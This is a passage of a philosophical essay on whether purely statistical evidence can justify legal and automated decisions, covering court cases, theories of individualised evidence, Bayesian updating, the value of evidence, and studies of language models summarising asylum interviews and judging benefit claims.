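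In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) and later cases, British courts made an exception. Ross reads these cases as accepting statistics about risk in place of proof of causation, and as letting a worker recover the full sum from any employer who had materially increased the risk, though he acknowledges that this reading is open to legal dispute. Lord Bingham wrote that any injustice to the employers was "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim".

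The American case *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* concerned DES, a drug that doctors gave pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Decades later the daughters could not tell which company had made their mothers' tablets. The court divided liability among the negligent manufacturers by market share.

In these cases every defendant had been negligent, so the court's only risk was holding a careless company responsible for the illness of someone it hadn't harmed. In the bus example, one company may have done nothing wrong. Ross would still divide liability. Suppose the Blue Bus Company runs 65% of the buses and the Red Bus Company 35%. If the court dismisses the claim, the victim bears the whole loss. If the companies pay by market share, the victim recovers everything, and the injustice is the share the uninvolved company pays. That share is 35%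 of the loss if a blue bus caused the accident and 65% if a red one did, which is less than the whole loss in either case.

Someone who agrees with Holm could accept much of this. Under market-share liability, a court divides the damages among companies without having to believe that a particular company caused a particular injury, so it avoids the yes-or-no judgement that statistics supposedly cannot support. Most automated decisions, such as whether a county visits Hannah, don't allow this compromise because the answer must be yes or no.

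Ross's argument also applies only when the injured party cannot get ordinary evidence. He adds that it counts against a defendant who could easily have preserved such evidence, such as a bus company that could have put trackers in its vehicles. By the same reasoning, a county that could telephone Hannah's school has a weak excuse for relying on her score. A health service with too few eye specialists to examine every patient has a better excuse, because if it refused to use statistics, some patients would lose their sight while waiting.

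Krauss goes further and holds that statistical evidence alone can be enough for civil liability and even a criminal conviction. On this view, relevant evidence deserves its proper weight unless there is a strong reason to discount it, and ignoring accurate evidence harms victims. Even if statistics cannot produce belief and blame requires belief, the philosophers still have to show that the purpose of a trial is to assign blame. That is especially doubtful in civil cases, since one prominent theory holds that the main purpose of accident law is to reduce the cost of accidents.

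Krauss also notes that appeal courts have upheld convictions that rested on a DNA match alone, and that statistics can be enough to establish employment discrimination. He adds that, in a dispute about unpaid work at a meat-processing plant, the US Supreme Court let workers rely on the average time it took to put on protective gear. These examples show that the law sometimes lets statistics suffice, but they don't prove that Hank should be convicted. Krauss himself reports the reply that a DNA match is persuasive because the defendant's presence best explains it, whereas the headcount in the yard needs no such explanation.

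Another example shows the unfairness that critics fear. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom 499 paid a dollar each and 501 climbed the fence. Each spectator has a 50.1% probability of not having paid, which is just enough for a civil claim. The organiser could therefore sue all 1,000 and collect $1,000 for a loss of $501, including $499 from people who had already paid. Krauss suggests that civil courts might accept this, since they already tolerate a high rate of error, or that each spectator might pay only about half a dollar. The example closely matches automated systems because they apply the same rule to everyone. If a calibrated system refuses 10,000 applicants, each with a 90% probability of default, its operator knows in advance that about 1,000 of them would have repaid.

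### A reason that other values can outweigh

Buchak considers whether the cost rule could accommodate the common verdict about Hank by treating reliance on statistics alone as a further cost. Call it *e*. The threshold for acting on statistics is then

(*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *e*) / (*C*<sub>FP</sub> + *C*<sub>FN</sub>).

With losses of 9 and 1 and *e* = 0.95, the threshold for conviction rises from 0.9 to 0.995. The court now acquits Hank on the headcount but still convicts him on the witness's testimony. Buchak rejects this solution for blame because a high enough probability, such as 99.9%, would outweigh the extra loss and require the court to convict. She thinks blaming someone on statistics alone is wrong even then.

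Holm accepts that a high probability can be enough to decide an allocation, which Buchak denies for blame. He treats his argument as giving only a *pro tanto* reason, which accuracy, fairness or other values may outweigh. This makes his position more plausible but brings him closer to the people who weigh costs. In Hannah's case, the extra cost *e* favours getting other evidence first, if the county can do so cheaply enough. It doesn't favour inaction, because visiting her and screening her out would both rest on the same score, so *e* applies to both and leaves the threshold where it was.

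Holm uses the eye-screening programme to test how far to take the argument. The argument seems to rule out letting software decide who sees a specialist, which he finds hard to accept where specialists are scarce. He concludes that a health service may use the software if it openly explains why gaining efficiency is morally better, all things considered, than using a procedure that rests on adequate evidence.

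## Whether an algorithm's output is evidence about the individual

Holm's Merit Argument counts against an automated decision only if the algorithm's output is purely statistical evidence. Holm thinks it is, because a score places a person in a group. He thinks this applies equally to software that scores a photograph of Harry's retina and software that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record.

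But almost any evidence fits that description. A court could group a witness's report with others made at a similar distance and in similar light, 95% of which might be true. Bolinger, in *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence*, points out that eyewitness testimony also depends on a generalisation. A witness's description of a man's height, hair and car points to the defendant only because few other people match it. The use of group frequencies therefore can't be what distinguishes the witness's testimony from the headcount in the prison yard, and philosophers have proposed several other differences.

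### What purely statistical evidence might lack

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, proposed that the missing element is an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute, which makes evidence individualised. In her example, which resembles the Blue Bus case, there is a 60% probability that the cab in an accident belonged to the Red Cab company. A witness reports a Red Cab taxi because one was there, whereas the size of the company's fleet doesn't depend on which cab caused the accident. A court that found against the company because of its fleet size could be right only by luck. A handout on the article from MIT OpenCourseWare describes individualised evidence as a kind of guarantee against such luck.

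Enoch, Spectre and Fisher argue that statistical evidence, such as the headcount, lacks what epistemologists call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if one would most probably not have held it had it been false. If Hank had not joined the attack, the witness would probably not have named him, but a court relying on the headcount would still have thought him guilty.

The legal scholar Michael Pardo has discussed a related condition called safety. Evidence for a claim is safe if no small change in the circumstances would make the claim false while leaving the evidence the same. To test for sensitivity, one instead supposes that the claim is false and checks whether the evidence disappears. Hank could easily have been the prisoner who stood aside, so the headcount is unsafe.

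Martin Smith's account uses explanation instead. Evidence gives a claim normic support if having the evidence while the claim is false would need more explanation than having it while the claim is true. If a video shows Hank hitting the guard but he did not do it, the video needs an explanation, such as tampering by an employee. If the headcount is right, one of the hundred had to be innocent, so Hank's innocence would need no explanation.

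Elizabeth Jackson holds that some evidence for a claim also brings to mind the possibility that the claim is false, and that such evidence can justify high confidence in the claim but not belief. For example, anyone who properly understands that 99 of 100 prisoners attacked the guard will think of the one who didn't.

Schmidt and colleagues prefer Smith's account because it treats misleading and accurate evidence alike. If a witness is mistaken about Hank, his guilt didn't cause her testimony, so on Thomson's account the testimony isn't individualised. A court would therefore have to know whether Hank was guilty before it could classify the evidence. Enoch and colleagues reply that evidence qualifies if it would be sensitive if the claim were true, and Thomson could say something similar.

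The causal account has another difficulty if it is meant to explain why people are reluctant to rely on statistics. Chiao mentions an experiment by the psychologist Gary Wells which suggests that they are equally reluctant whether or not the defendant's own actions caused the statistic.

### A reoffending score and a retinal image

One way to compare the accounts is to apply them to two outputs that are equally likely to be right. Suppose a judge is sentencing a 22-year-old man with four earlier convictions, and software that uses only his age and record reports that nine in ten such people reoffend. Suppose also that Harry returns to the clinic, where the software now reports that nine in ten patients with retinas like his have diabetic eye disease. Real reoffending scores are much less accurate than this, but equal probabilities make the other differences between the cases easier to see.

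Diabetic eye disease damages small blood vessels in the retina. The damage shows in the photograph, and the software responds to it, so if Harry has the disease, it is part of the reason for his score. But a future crime cannot have caused a present score. A defender of the score could point to a common cause, such as a violent temper that led to the earlier convictions and will lead to the next offence. Thomson's word "appropriate" may allow for a common cause, although a temper doesn't explain the man's age.

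If Harry's eyes were healthy, his photograph would most probably look different and score lower. The young man would still be 22 with four convictions even if he were going to stay out of trouble, so his score would be no lower, although most people who stay out of trouble may well have lower scores.

For safety and normic support, it matters why one in ten patients with images like Harry's turn out to be healthy. If the usual reason is dirt on the lens or another disease that leaves similar marks, each error has an explanation, as it would if a video had been doctored. But if healthy and diseased retinas simply look alike at this score, Harry's being healthy needs no more explanation than Hank's being innocent. The young man's case is similar, because someone with a high score may never reoffend, and this needs no special explanation.

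Jackson's distinction depends partly on how the software presents its result. A result given as "nine in ten" draws attention to the one patient in ten who is an exception, while a picture with the damaged vessels marked might not.

| What the evidence needs | Reoffending score | Retinal image |
|---|---|---|
| A causal link to the fact | Probably not, unless a lasting trait explains both the record and the later offence | Yes, if the disease caused the marks that raised the score |
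| Sensitivity | No, his age and record would be the same | Yes, if a healthy eye would most probably have scored lower |
| Safety | No, he could easily stay out of trouble | Only if a healthy eye could not easily have produced the image |
| Normic support | No, staying out of trouble needs no special explanation | Yes, if a false alarm would need an explanation |
| No salient possibility of error | No | Not if the clinic sees only "nine in ten", but perhaps if it sees the damage marked |

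Holm is therefore right to classify the reoffending score as purely statistical, but too quick to classify the output from the eye image the same way. He could reply that the decision-maker receives only a number, however the software produced it. This reply is most convincing on Jackson's account. On the other accounts, it matters where the number came from, and a clinic knows that its software examined the patient's own eye. If a clear image is evidence about the patient, Holm's argument may not rule out automated eye screening.

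This defence of the image assumes that the software responds to the damage. Suppose it had instead learned to estimate a patient's age from the photograph and relied on the disease being more common in older diabetics. Harry's score would then resemble the young man's, because the signs of age would be there whether or not Harry was ill. The two versions could be equally accurate, so a standalone test would not tell them apart. The developer would also have to find out which parts of the image affect the score.

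Harry's original score of 2 out of 10 is weaker evidence. The clean photograph shows his own eyes, but two in ten patients with such photographs are ill, which suggests that the disease often doesn't show up in a way the software can detect.

Hannah's score may combine two kinds of information. A parent's old conviction is like the young man's record, since it would be there whether or not anyone was mistreating her. But a series of hospital visits for injuries could be an effect of mistreatment. Because the score is a single number, the county can't tell from a 3 how much of it concerns Hannah's own situation.

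### A risk score and a DNA match in court

Schmidt and her co-authors make a similar distinction between two programs that American courts have used. One of them, COMPAS, contributed to Eric Loomis's sentence. It predicts reoffending from a person's criminal record and an interview. They classify its predictions as bare statistics because a person could share all the features of a high-risk group and never offend again, without anything unusual having happened. They argue that a severe sentence, like a conviction, needs better evidence than this.

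Schmidt and colleagues think some predictions rest on more than bare statistics. Suppose a mother reports that her son has been taking harder drugs for years, has become less reliable and is increasingly in trouble with the law. If he suddenly stopped offending, people would look for a reason, such as a new relationship or a religious conversion. Her report therefore gives normic support to the prediction that he will offend again. Schmidt and colleagues accept that such a report may be unreliable and that software could in principle make individualised predictions. The COMPAS questionnaire already covers jobs, social ties and aggression, so it isn't clear how much a mother's account must add to such answers to count as a different kind of evidence.

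Their second program, TrueAllele, compares DNA. In 2012 the police arrested Martell Chubbs for a 1977 rape and murder. The only evidence connecting him to the crime was a DNA trace that matched his profile in a national database. TrueAllele calculated that the match was 1.62 quintillion times as probable if Chubbs had left the trace as if an unrelated Black person had. The philosophers assume that the murderer left the trace and that any of California's roughly 800,000 Black men at the time could have been the murderer. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 800,000 by this likelihood ratio gives odds of about two trillion to one that the DNA came from Chubbs.

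On their interpretation, a court that relies on such a match is inferring the best explanation of the evidence. If Chubbs left the trace, a single chain of events leads from his DNA to the match. If someone else did, that person and Chubbs must share a profile, which would be an enormous coincidence. The match is then individualised evidence, even though the software uses statistics to produce it. Smith is more pessimistic about DNA matches.

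Schmidt and her co-authors limit this argument to extreme probabilities. If a match made it only 95% probable that a suspect had left the trace, they say, a coincidence would not be surprising enough for his guilt to be the best explanation. But whether the probability is 95% or extreme, a false match involves two people with separate histories, and only the improbability of the coincidence differs. It is therefore hard to see how the argument from explanation could be independent of probability. They reply that probabilities can affect which explanation is best without alone determining it, and they decline to name a threshold.

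The threshold need not be the same for every kind of output. A 95% DNA match can be false even when nothing has gone wrong, because another person may share the profile. If nearly all of an eye-screening program's errors come from dirty lenses or other diseases, its 90% classification of a retinal image could have normic support even though a 95% DNA match does not.

The Chubbs case also depends heavily on which laboratory's estimate one accepts. The company that first analysed the trace estimated that one in 10,000 Black people would match it. Among 800,000 men, that would produce about 80 coincidental matches, and the probability that Chubbs was the source would be little more than 1%. Schmidt and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that TrueAllele's figure is correct. They also treat Chubbs as having been convicted on the match, but according to the headline of the news report they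 cite, he pleaded no contest, so a jury may never have had to decide whether the match was enough.

### What criminal law owes the individual

Loomis complained that the court had not sentenced him as an individual. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, asks what that right protects, and her answer doesn't depend on a special kind of evidence. (She and Bolinger are the same philosopher.)

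Jorgensen concludes that the right to be treated as an individual is a claim to a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of criminal law, so offences by some members of a group do not justify extra burdens for the others. She sets conditions on any feature that an algorithm uses to predict crime. The right can't just be a right to personalised treatment, because an algorithm with many variables can fit a sentence to a defendant more closely than a fixed rule can, and the defendant may be worse off as a result. A presumption that people obey the law doesn't fully explain the right either, because a conviction ends the presumption and risk scores can still seem unfair at sentencing.

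- People must be able to control whether they have the feature.
- The authorities must make it clear that they use the feature, so that people can avoid it or challenge its use.
- If using the feature imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, the benefits to those same people must outweigh them.

Age fails the first condition, and for practical purposes a poor education and an address in a high-crime neighbourhood do too. A conviction is harder to classify because the young man could have avoided the conduct but cannot erase his record now. Jorgensen warns that data on arrests and convictions also reflect where the police look and whom they suspect.

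These conditions would exclude some of the best predictors. Jorgensen reports that a model using only date of birth and number of convictions predicted rearrest better than COMPAS, which uses up to 137 features and is right about 68% of the time. She doubts that the features she would allow are informative enough to justify using a tool for street crime. She considers financial crime more promising because one offender may have many victims and the people under suspicion can usually bear some extra scrutiny.

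Publishing the features an algorithm uses may help offenders avoid them and carry on offending, but Jorgensen argues that this is a serious problem only when the link between feature and crime is weak. If the police announce that they watch for bulk purchases of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, a would-be bomber who stops buying it also gives up a step towards a bombing. Algorithms that discover unexpected patterns are a harder case, because they can count a harmless feature against people who had no way of knowing that it would matter.

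Jorgensen designed the conditions for criminal law, so they don't justify ignoring Harry's retina, even though he can't control it. She accepts that the interest behind the right may extend beyond criminal law. If a county were more likely to investigate parents because they were poor, those parents could make much the same complaint as a defendant who received a longer sentence because of his address.

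### Generalisations and long-run accuracy

Chiao doubts that the demand for individualised evidence is a good reason to reject algorithms in court. His comparison of two bail judges shows that a judge who relies on personal impressions also generalises. The best reply is that evidence can be individualised even if we need a generalisation to assess it. We need a generalisation about witnesses to know how far to trust a witness's report, but the report still depends on what happened in the yard. This reply preserves the distinction between individualised and other evidence, but it doesn't show that the judge's evidence is individualised. A defendant's nervous manner in court isn't caused by a future failure to appear, so the judge's evidence may be no more individualised than the algorithm's.

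Courts have also struggled with this distinction. Charles Shonubi smuggled heroin into the United States on eight trips, but the authorities knew the weight of only one load. At sentencing, the trial court first multiplied that load by eight. After an appeal, it used the average amount seized from other couriers at the same airport, and the appeal court objected that these figures were not specifically about Shonubi. Bolinger cites the legal scholar Peter Tillers, who complained that a demand for specific evidence would also exclude inferences from a person's own past. Chiao adds that courts have a duty to treat like cases alike, which they can't do without deciding which features of other cases matter.

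The demand for evidence about the individual can also work against people with a grievance. In *McCleskey v Kemp* (1987), a prisoner on death row presented statistics showing that Georgia was far more likely to execute people who had killed white victims. The US Supreme Court assumed that the figures were sound, but ruled against him by five votes to four because they didn't show that anyone had discriminated in his own case. The figures could count as direct evidence for a claim about Georgia's system, but the court required proof about his own sentence.

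Chiao also argues from DNA matches, which are statistical and which courts accept. Schmidt and colleagues answer that an extreme match is individualised. Thomson answers more simply that a culprit's presence causes the DNA to be at the scene. Chiao objects that the headcount is also causally linked to the defendant, since 98 prisoners would have attacked the guard instead of 99 if he had stood aside. But a court would be almost as ready to convict him on a count of 98, so the link is too weak to help decide whether he took part.

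His most general criticism is that evidence can track the truth over many cases even if it fails to in one. He would count how often a rule gives the right answer, rather than ask what a court would have believed if Hank were innocent. Suppose the rule is to convict everyone who was in the yard. Among the hundred prisoners, it catches all 99 attackers but also the one innocent man, so its specificity is zero. If the suspects also include 9,900 people in the nearby town, the rule clears all of them, and its specificity rises to 99.99%.

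Chiao acknowledges that nobody should get credit for clearing people who were never under suspicion. Once a court knows that the attackers were in the yard, the townspeople are irrelevant, and the rule doesn't distinguish Hank from the others. His measure therefore captures part of what seems wrong with the headcount, but it doesn't settle whether to convict, which still depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

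Another paper, *Statistical Evidence is Random Picking Evidence*, argues that the problem is how the person is selected. A prosecutor who has only the headcount could have charged any other prisoner on the same evidence as Hank. This seems right about the prison yard case, but its application to algorithms is less clear, because they usually assess everyone who applies for a loan or is due to be sentenced.

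Georgi Gardiner, a philosopher whom Chiao quotes, thinks that a wrongful conviction should at least result from something abnormal. Chiao answers that an innocent man in prison suffers the same wrong whether he was convicted on a witness's testimony or on a statistic. That is hard to deny, but errors with a specific cause are easier to correct. Harry's clinic can clean the lens and take another photograph. If software wrongly predicts that a man will reoffend, he can't point to any fault in his score, and he has little chance to disprove the prediction while he is in prison.

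### The incentive to obey the law

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher objected on practical grounds that convicting on statistics weakens the incentive to obey the law. That incentive depends on how much breaking the law raises a person's chance of punishment. Suppose a witness will testify for or against each prisoner and is right 95% of the time. An attacker then has a 95% chance of punishment and an innocent prisoner a 5% chance, a difference of 90 percentage points. If the court convicts everyone who was in the yard, both chances are 100%, and a prisoner who expects the others to attack gains nothing by standing aside.

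Schmidt and her co-authors extend this to sentencing. A convict who expects a high-risk classification whatever she does has less reason to change. The young man's score would give him only a partial reason to change, because he can avoid further convictions but cannot control his age.

Chiao replies that the strength of the argument varies from case to case. It depends partly on how much the use of statistics reduces deterrence. A company with regular legal advice may know how courts treat evidence, but someone who never expects to be in court will not adjust to it. It also depends on how much people obey the law out of fear of punishment. Most people have moral and social reasons not to assault a guard, whatever evidence the courts accept.

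He estimates neither effect, so his reply shows only that the loss of deterrence might be small. The loss is likely to be larger where people deal with the same system repeatedly and learn what affects their score. But learning this can also strengthen incentives. A credit score that rises when borrowers pay on time gives them a reason to do so, even if the score is purely statistical evidence about their next loan.

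## How further evidence changes the conclusion

Few agencies have nothing but a score. After the software flags a call, a caseworker can telephone the child's school, read a doctor's letter or ring the caller back. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which each new piece of evidence should change the estimate, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

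In the county with a 10% base rate, a flag multiplies the odds of mistreatment by 4.5, from 1:9 to 1:2, a probability of one third. Suppose a teacher who doesn't know about the flag then reports unexplained bruises, and that teachers make such reports six times as often about mistreated children as about others. The odds rise to 3:1. Suppose instead that a hospital record shows a thorough examination last week with no sign of harm, and that such a record is one twentieth as likely for a mistreated child as for another child. The odds fall from 1:2 to 1:40. Finally, suppose the caseworker finds only the old referrals that caused the flag. If the algorithm weighted them correctly, the odds stay at 1:2, however alarming the referrals are to read.

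| Evidence in addition to the flag | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability of mistreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1:2 | 33% |
| A teacher reports bruises | 6 | 3:1 | 75% |
| A recent examination found no harm | 0.05 | 1:40 | 2% |
| The old referrals that the algorithm already used | 1 | 1:2 | 33% |

The teacher's report alone would not have been enough either, because it gives odds of 6:9, or a probability of 40%. A county that treats both mistakes as equally bad should therefore act on the flag and the report together, but not on either one alone.

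A teacher's report of bruises also matters to Holm's argument, which concerns only decisions that rest on purely statistical evidence. The report is evidence about this particular child. But a token amount of such evidence can hardly be enough. If a score gives a probability of 90% and a neighbour's vague remark has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the probability rises to about 91%, and nearly all the support still comes from the score. To answer Holm, an agency therefore needs additional evidence that is strong in its own right, not just one more document in every file.

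### Counting the same fact twice

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the flag and the teacher's report are independent given whether the child is mistreated. Among mistreated children, teachers must report bruises as often about flagged children as about unflagged ones, and the same must hold among children who are not mistreated. Flags and reports will still tend to occur together across all children, because mistreatment makes both more likely. If they are not independent in this way, the caseworker needs the report's ratio among flagged children only. A report from a teacher who has heard the rumour that prompted the old referrals, or who knows about the flag, probably multiplies the odds by less than 6.

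Chiao compares a bail judge who uses a risk tool with one who decides personally. The tool and the second judge both use the defendant's age, sex and alleged offence, so a judge who combined the tool's result with a personal assessment could easily count the offence twice. Many tools, including COMPAS, also use the criminal record. Suppose one defendant in five reoffends, which is odds of 1:4, and a long record triples the odds. A score that includes the record gives 3:4, or 43%. If the judge then triples the odds again because of the record, they become 9:4, or 69%, although the evidence supports only 43%.

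The extreme case is a man in an example of Wittgenstein's, which *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites. He doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same newspaper to check it. Real overlaps are usually partial. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then *k* sources are worth

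*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Three sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.5. At that correlation, no number of sources is ever worth more than two.

Shao and colleagues also worked out an example closer to a caseworker's situation, in which each report gives a yes-or-no answer that is right 65% of the time. One report multiplies the odds by 1.9. Three independent reports that agree multiply them by 6.4. If the three agreeing reports come from one source and their correctness has a correlation of 0.6, they multiply the odds by only 2.2.

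Telling people or machines to count each source once is a common remedy, but it can discard real evidence. The researchers gave this instruction to four language models and compared their answers with the exact probability. When the reports were independent, two of the strongest models followed the instruction in all 744 cases. Their answers were almost exact without the instruction but typically about 21 percentage points off with it. A smaller model also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but better when they were copies. A caseworker who dismisses a teacher's report because "we already knew about this family" may be making the same mistake as the two strong models.

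### Why more evidence should help

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that anyone estimating a probability should use all the evidence they have, a rule known as the principle of total evidence. Holm's county breaks this rule because its software doesn't use what the caller told the county about Hannah.

The principle seems obvious, but philosophers found it hard to justify. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the history. In an example that the logician Janina Hosiasson published in 1931, someone draws a card from a full pack and lays it face down. The probability that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. They then notice a mark on its back and know that only a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, so the probability is now 1/5. Both figures are correct given the evidence behind them. Likewise, three in ten may be the right figure for children with records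 like Hannah's, and a different figure may be right for such children when someone has also made a call like this one about them. In 1957 A. J. Ayer asked why, if both probabilities are correct, anyone should prefer the one based on more evidence.

The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof about decisions. Someone who must choose between several acts can first make a free observation. Let *f*(*j*, *k*) be the expected value of act *j* if the observation has result *k*, multiplied by the probability of that result. Then

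Σ<sub>*k*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ max<sub>*j*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *f*(*j*, *k*).

A person who waits for the result can pick the best act for it, while a person who decides in advance must pick one act for every result. Waiting can't have a lower expected value, because someone who has seen the result can still do what they would have done anyway. The expected values are equal only if one act is best whatever the result, so that the evidence could not change the decision. Good added that consulting a record one already has is also an observation, so his theorem supports Carnap's principle as long as reading the record takes almost no resources.

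Hannah's county can use the same reasoning to decide whether to telephone schools. In the county with the 10% base rate, 90 of the 270 flagged calls concern a mistreated child. If teachers would report bruises for 60% of the mistreated children and 10% of the others, the ratio of 6 used above, the county would hear worrying reports about 54 mistreated children and 18 others, and reassuring reports about 36 mistreated children and 162 others. A reassuring report would lower the probability of mistreatment from 33% to 18%. The table gives the county's losses in needless visits.

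| A missed child is as bad as | Best policy without telephoning | Loss | Best policy after telephoning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 needless visit | Visit nobody | 90 | Visit if the report is worrying | 54 |
| 4 needless visits | Visit everyone flagged | 180 | Visit if the report is worrying | 162 |
| 5 needless visits | Visit everyone flagged | 180 | Visit everyone flagged | 180 |

In the middle row, telephoning is worthwhile if all 270 conversations together cost less than 18 needless visits. In the last row, it is worth nothing, because the county would visit even if the calls were reassuring. The same applies to a county that plans to visit everybody and only wants to confirm its flags first, so it should not take up the teachers' time with calls.

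Good's theorem is about expected value, so particular people can still be worse off. In the middle row, the county that telephones fails to visit 36 mistreated children whom it would otherwise have seen. It accepts this to avoid 162 needless visits. The theorem also assumes that the decision-maker updates probabilities by Bayes' rule, so it does not guarantee a benefit to someone who overreacts to a vivid report.

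In *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, Graves (1989) extended the result to uncertain evidence, such as when a bad phone line leaves the caseworker only fairly sure what the teacher said. In *Don’t Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem may still be false. They think looking first is rational only when it makes one's act depend on the answer to a question. The county's decision in the middle row meets this condition, because whether it visits depends on whether the teacher has noticed anything.

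### How complete the evidence is

Two children can each have a one-in-three probability of mistreatment on very different evidence. For one, the county has only three old records. For the other, it also has school reports, a doctor's letter and a long interview, some worrying and some reassuring, which leave the probability at one third. John Maynard Keynes called the amount of evidence behind a probability its weight. He thought the completeness of the information, as well as the probability, seemed relevant to action, but he found the question "highly perplexing" and thought it hard to say much that was useful about it.

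Good's theorem explains part of Keynes's idea. If the evidence is thin, there is probably more to find, and what the county finds could well change its decision, so it should investigate the first child's case before looking further into the second's. If the county must decide both cases immediately, or if no more evidence exists, the rule that compares the expected harm of mistakes gives the same answer for both. Someone who still objects more strongly to deciding the first case needs another reason, such as Holm's demand for a justified belief.

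### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose work since 1954 did much to show that simple formulas often predict better than experts, described a case in which one should ignore the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and one then learns that he has just broken his leg. If a newly broken leg is a thousand times less likely for someone who will go to the cinema than for someone who won't, the odds that he will go fall from 9:1 to about 1:111, a probability of under 1%.

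The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare. Data on a thousand evenings might not include one, so the equation's developers could not estimate the effect, though anyone who knows what legs do could predict it. Hannah's caseworker would be in a similar position if they discovered that the records behind Hannah's score belonged to another child with the same name. The software has no field for this mistake, but the caseworker should now give the score almost no weight.

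However, most apparent exceptions are not like this. In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and spoil more predictions than they correct. Nearly every file contains something unusual, and people who override a score often never learn how the case would have turned out otherwise.

Because exceptions are rare, a worker who spots most of them can still make decisions worse overall by seeing exceptions where there are none. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 cases contain a fact that makes the software's answer wrong, and that the software is right in 80% of the rest. A worker recognises nine of the ten, but also sees exceptions in 10% of the ordinary cases, which is 99 of them. Overriding the software in all 108 cases corrects about 29 answers and spoils 79. If the worker sees false exceptions in only 1% of ordinary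 cases, overriding corrects about 11 and spoils 8. An agency might therefore allow overrides only for verifiable facts that lie outside the algorithm's inputs and clearly have a large effect.

Comparing cases with identical inputs can show whether people know things the inputs leave out. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, compared emergency patients with internal bleeding who had the same values on all nine inputs to a risk score. Any algorithm that uses only those inputs must treat such patients alike. If doctors admit more of the ones who later do badly, they must have used other information, such as what they saw when examining them. The researchers found suggestive evidence that the doctors used such information, though most of the 669 groups of matching patients contained only a handful of people.

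### When the other evidence goes into the model

An agency can also give the extra evidence to the algorithm. A model that uses the teacher's report and the hospital record along with the old referrals may well make fewer mistakes. With enough past cases, it can also learn how far these sources overlap, so a caseworker doesn't have to guess. Language models make it possible to include letters and interviews that nobody has turned into structured data.

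Once a teacher's report has been used as input to the model, it can no longer corroborate the output. A caseworker who reads the report afterwards and becomes more confident in the output has counted the same evidence twice. If the agency acts on the output, the decision rests on exclusively algorithmic evidence, however much evidence went into the model. The caseworker can still check the original report to see whether the model misread it, but finding out whether the teacher was mistaken would take a new inquiry.

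The British asylum system now uses GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, to summarise for caseworkers the interviews in which applicants explain why they need protection. In the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers with summaries spent 23 minutes less per case reviewing transcripts, a reduction of about a third. A sample of their decisions was of similar quality to a comparison group's. However, technical specialists had first checked every summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot didn't test what happens when a caseworker receives a flawed summary. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, which made them harder to check.

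The department introduced the tool fully in April 2026. Alsherif and Deen (2026), a campaigner and a researcher who want the government to suspend the tool, object in their briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers don't have to check a summary against the original and that applicants can't see or correct the summary. Five weeks before the briefing, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), said in *Asylum*, a written answer to a parliamentary question, that decision-makers must read all the evidence and that the tool cannot decide a claim.

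Both statements can be true, since a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it line by line with the summary. If caseworkers read everything carefully, they still form their own view of the interview, but then much of the time saved must come from the summary making the transcript quicker to follow. If the summary replaces some of the reading, they may miss an omission, and the applicant, who would be most likely to notice it, never sees the summary.

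Language models also tend to decide cases even when the file is incomplete. For *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), Afane, Ouyang and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department to write 250 test questions about unemployment benefits. They deliberately left between one and four legally required facts out of just over half the questions. Given the relevant law and the department's guidance, four systems from late 2025 answered 84% to 90% of the complete questions correctly, but recognised on average only 15% of the incomplete ones as undecidable. One system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrongly refused benefits in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although nothing in those files disqualified the claimant.

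This is a practical example of Keynes's problem. The models gave an answer where a competent official would have asked another question. Telling them to withhold a decision when facts were missing helped, but made some withhold decisions too often. With that instruction, GPT 5.2 recognised 90% of the incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete ones fell from 85% to 68%.

Afane and colleagues did better by dividing the work into stages. The system lists the facts that the law requires, looks for each in the file, and reviews its findings before it can decide. It was right in 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. It also lists the missing facts, so an official knows what to ask the claimant. When the researchers merged the review into the previous stage, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%. A second reading by the same model can therefore catch errors in the first, even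 though it adds no evidence about the claimant. The test files were tidier than real ones, in which people contradict each other and it may be unclear which facts matter. Newer models may also do better without the extra stages.

Giving a model more to read can create problems. Irrelevant evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change a model's confidence, but *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that it lowered language models' confidence on most of the measures used. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child-welfare agency, found that language models could trace themes through case notes but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases. A caseworker who relied on the model's selection might therefore miss important notes.

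A model used in place of a second assessor can also simply repeat the first assessor's judgment. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared models with physicians and psychologists who assessed people with neurodevelopmental disorders. The two professions rated people's functioning similarly, but physicians were less likely to conclude that someone needed constant or long-term care. The models' decisions resembled the physicians'. An agency that replaced its psychologist with such a model would lose the assessment most likely to differ from the physician's.

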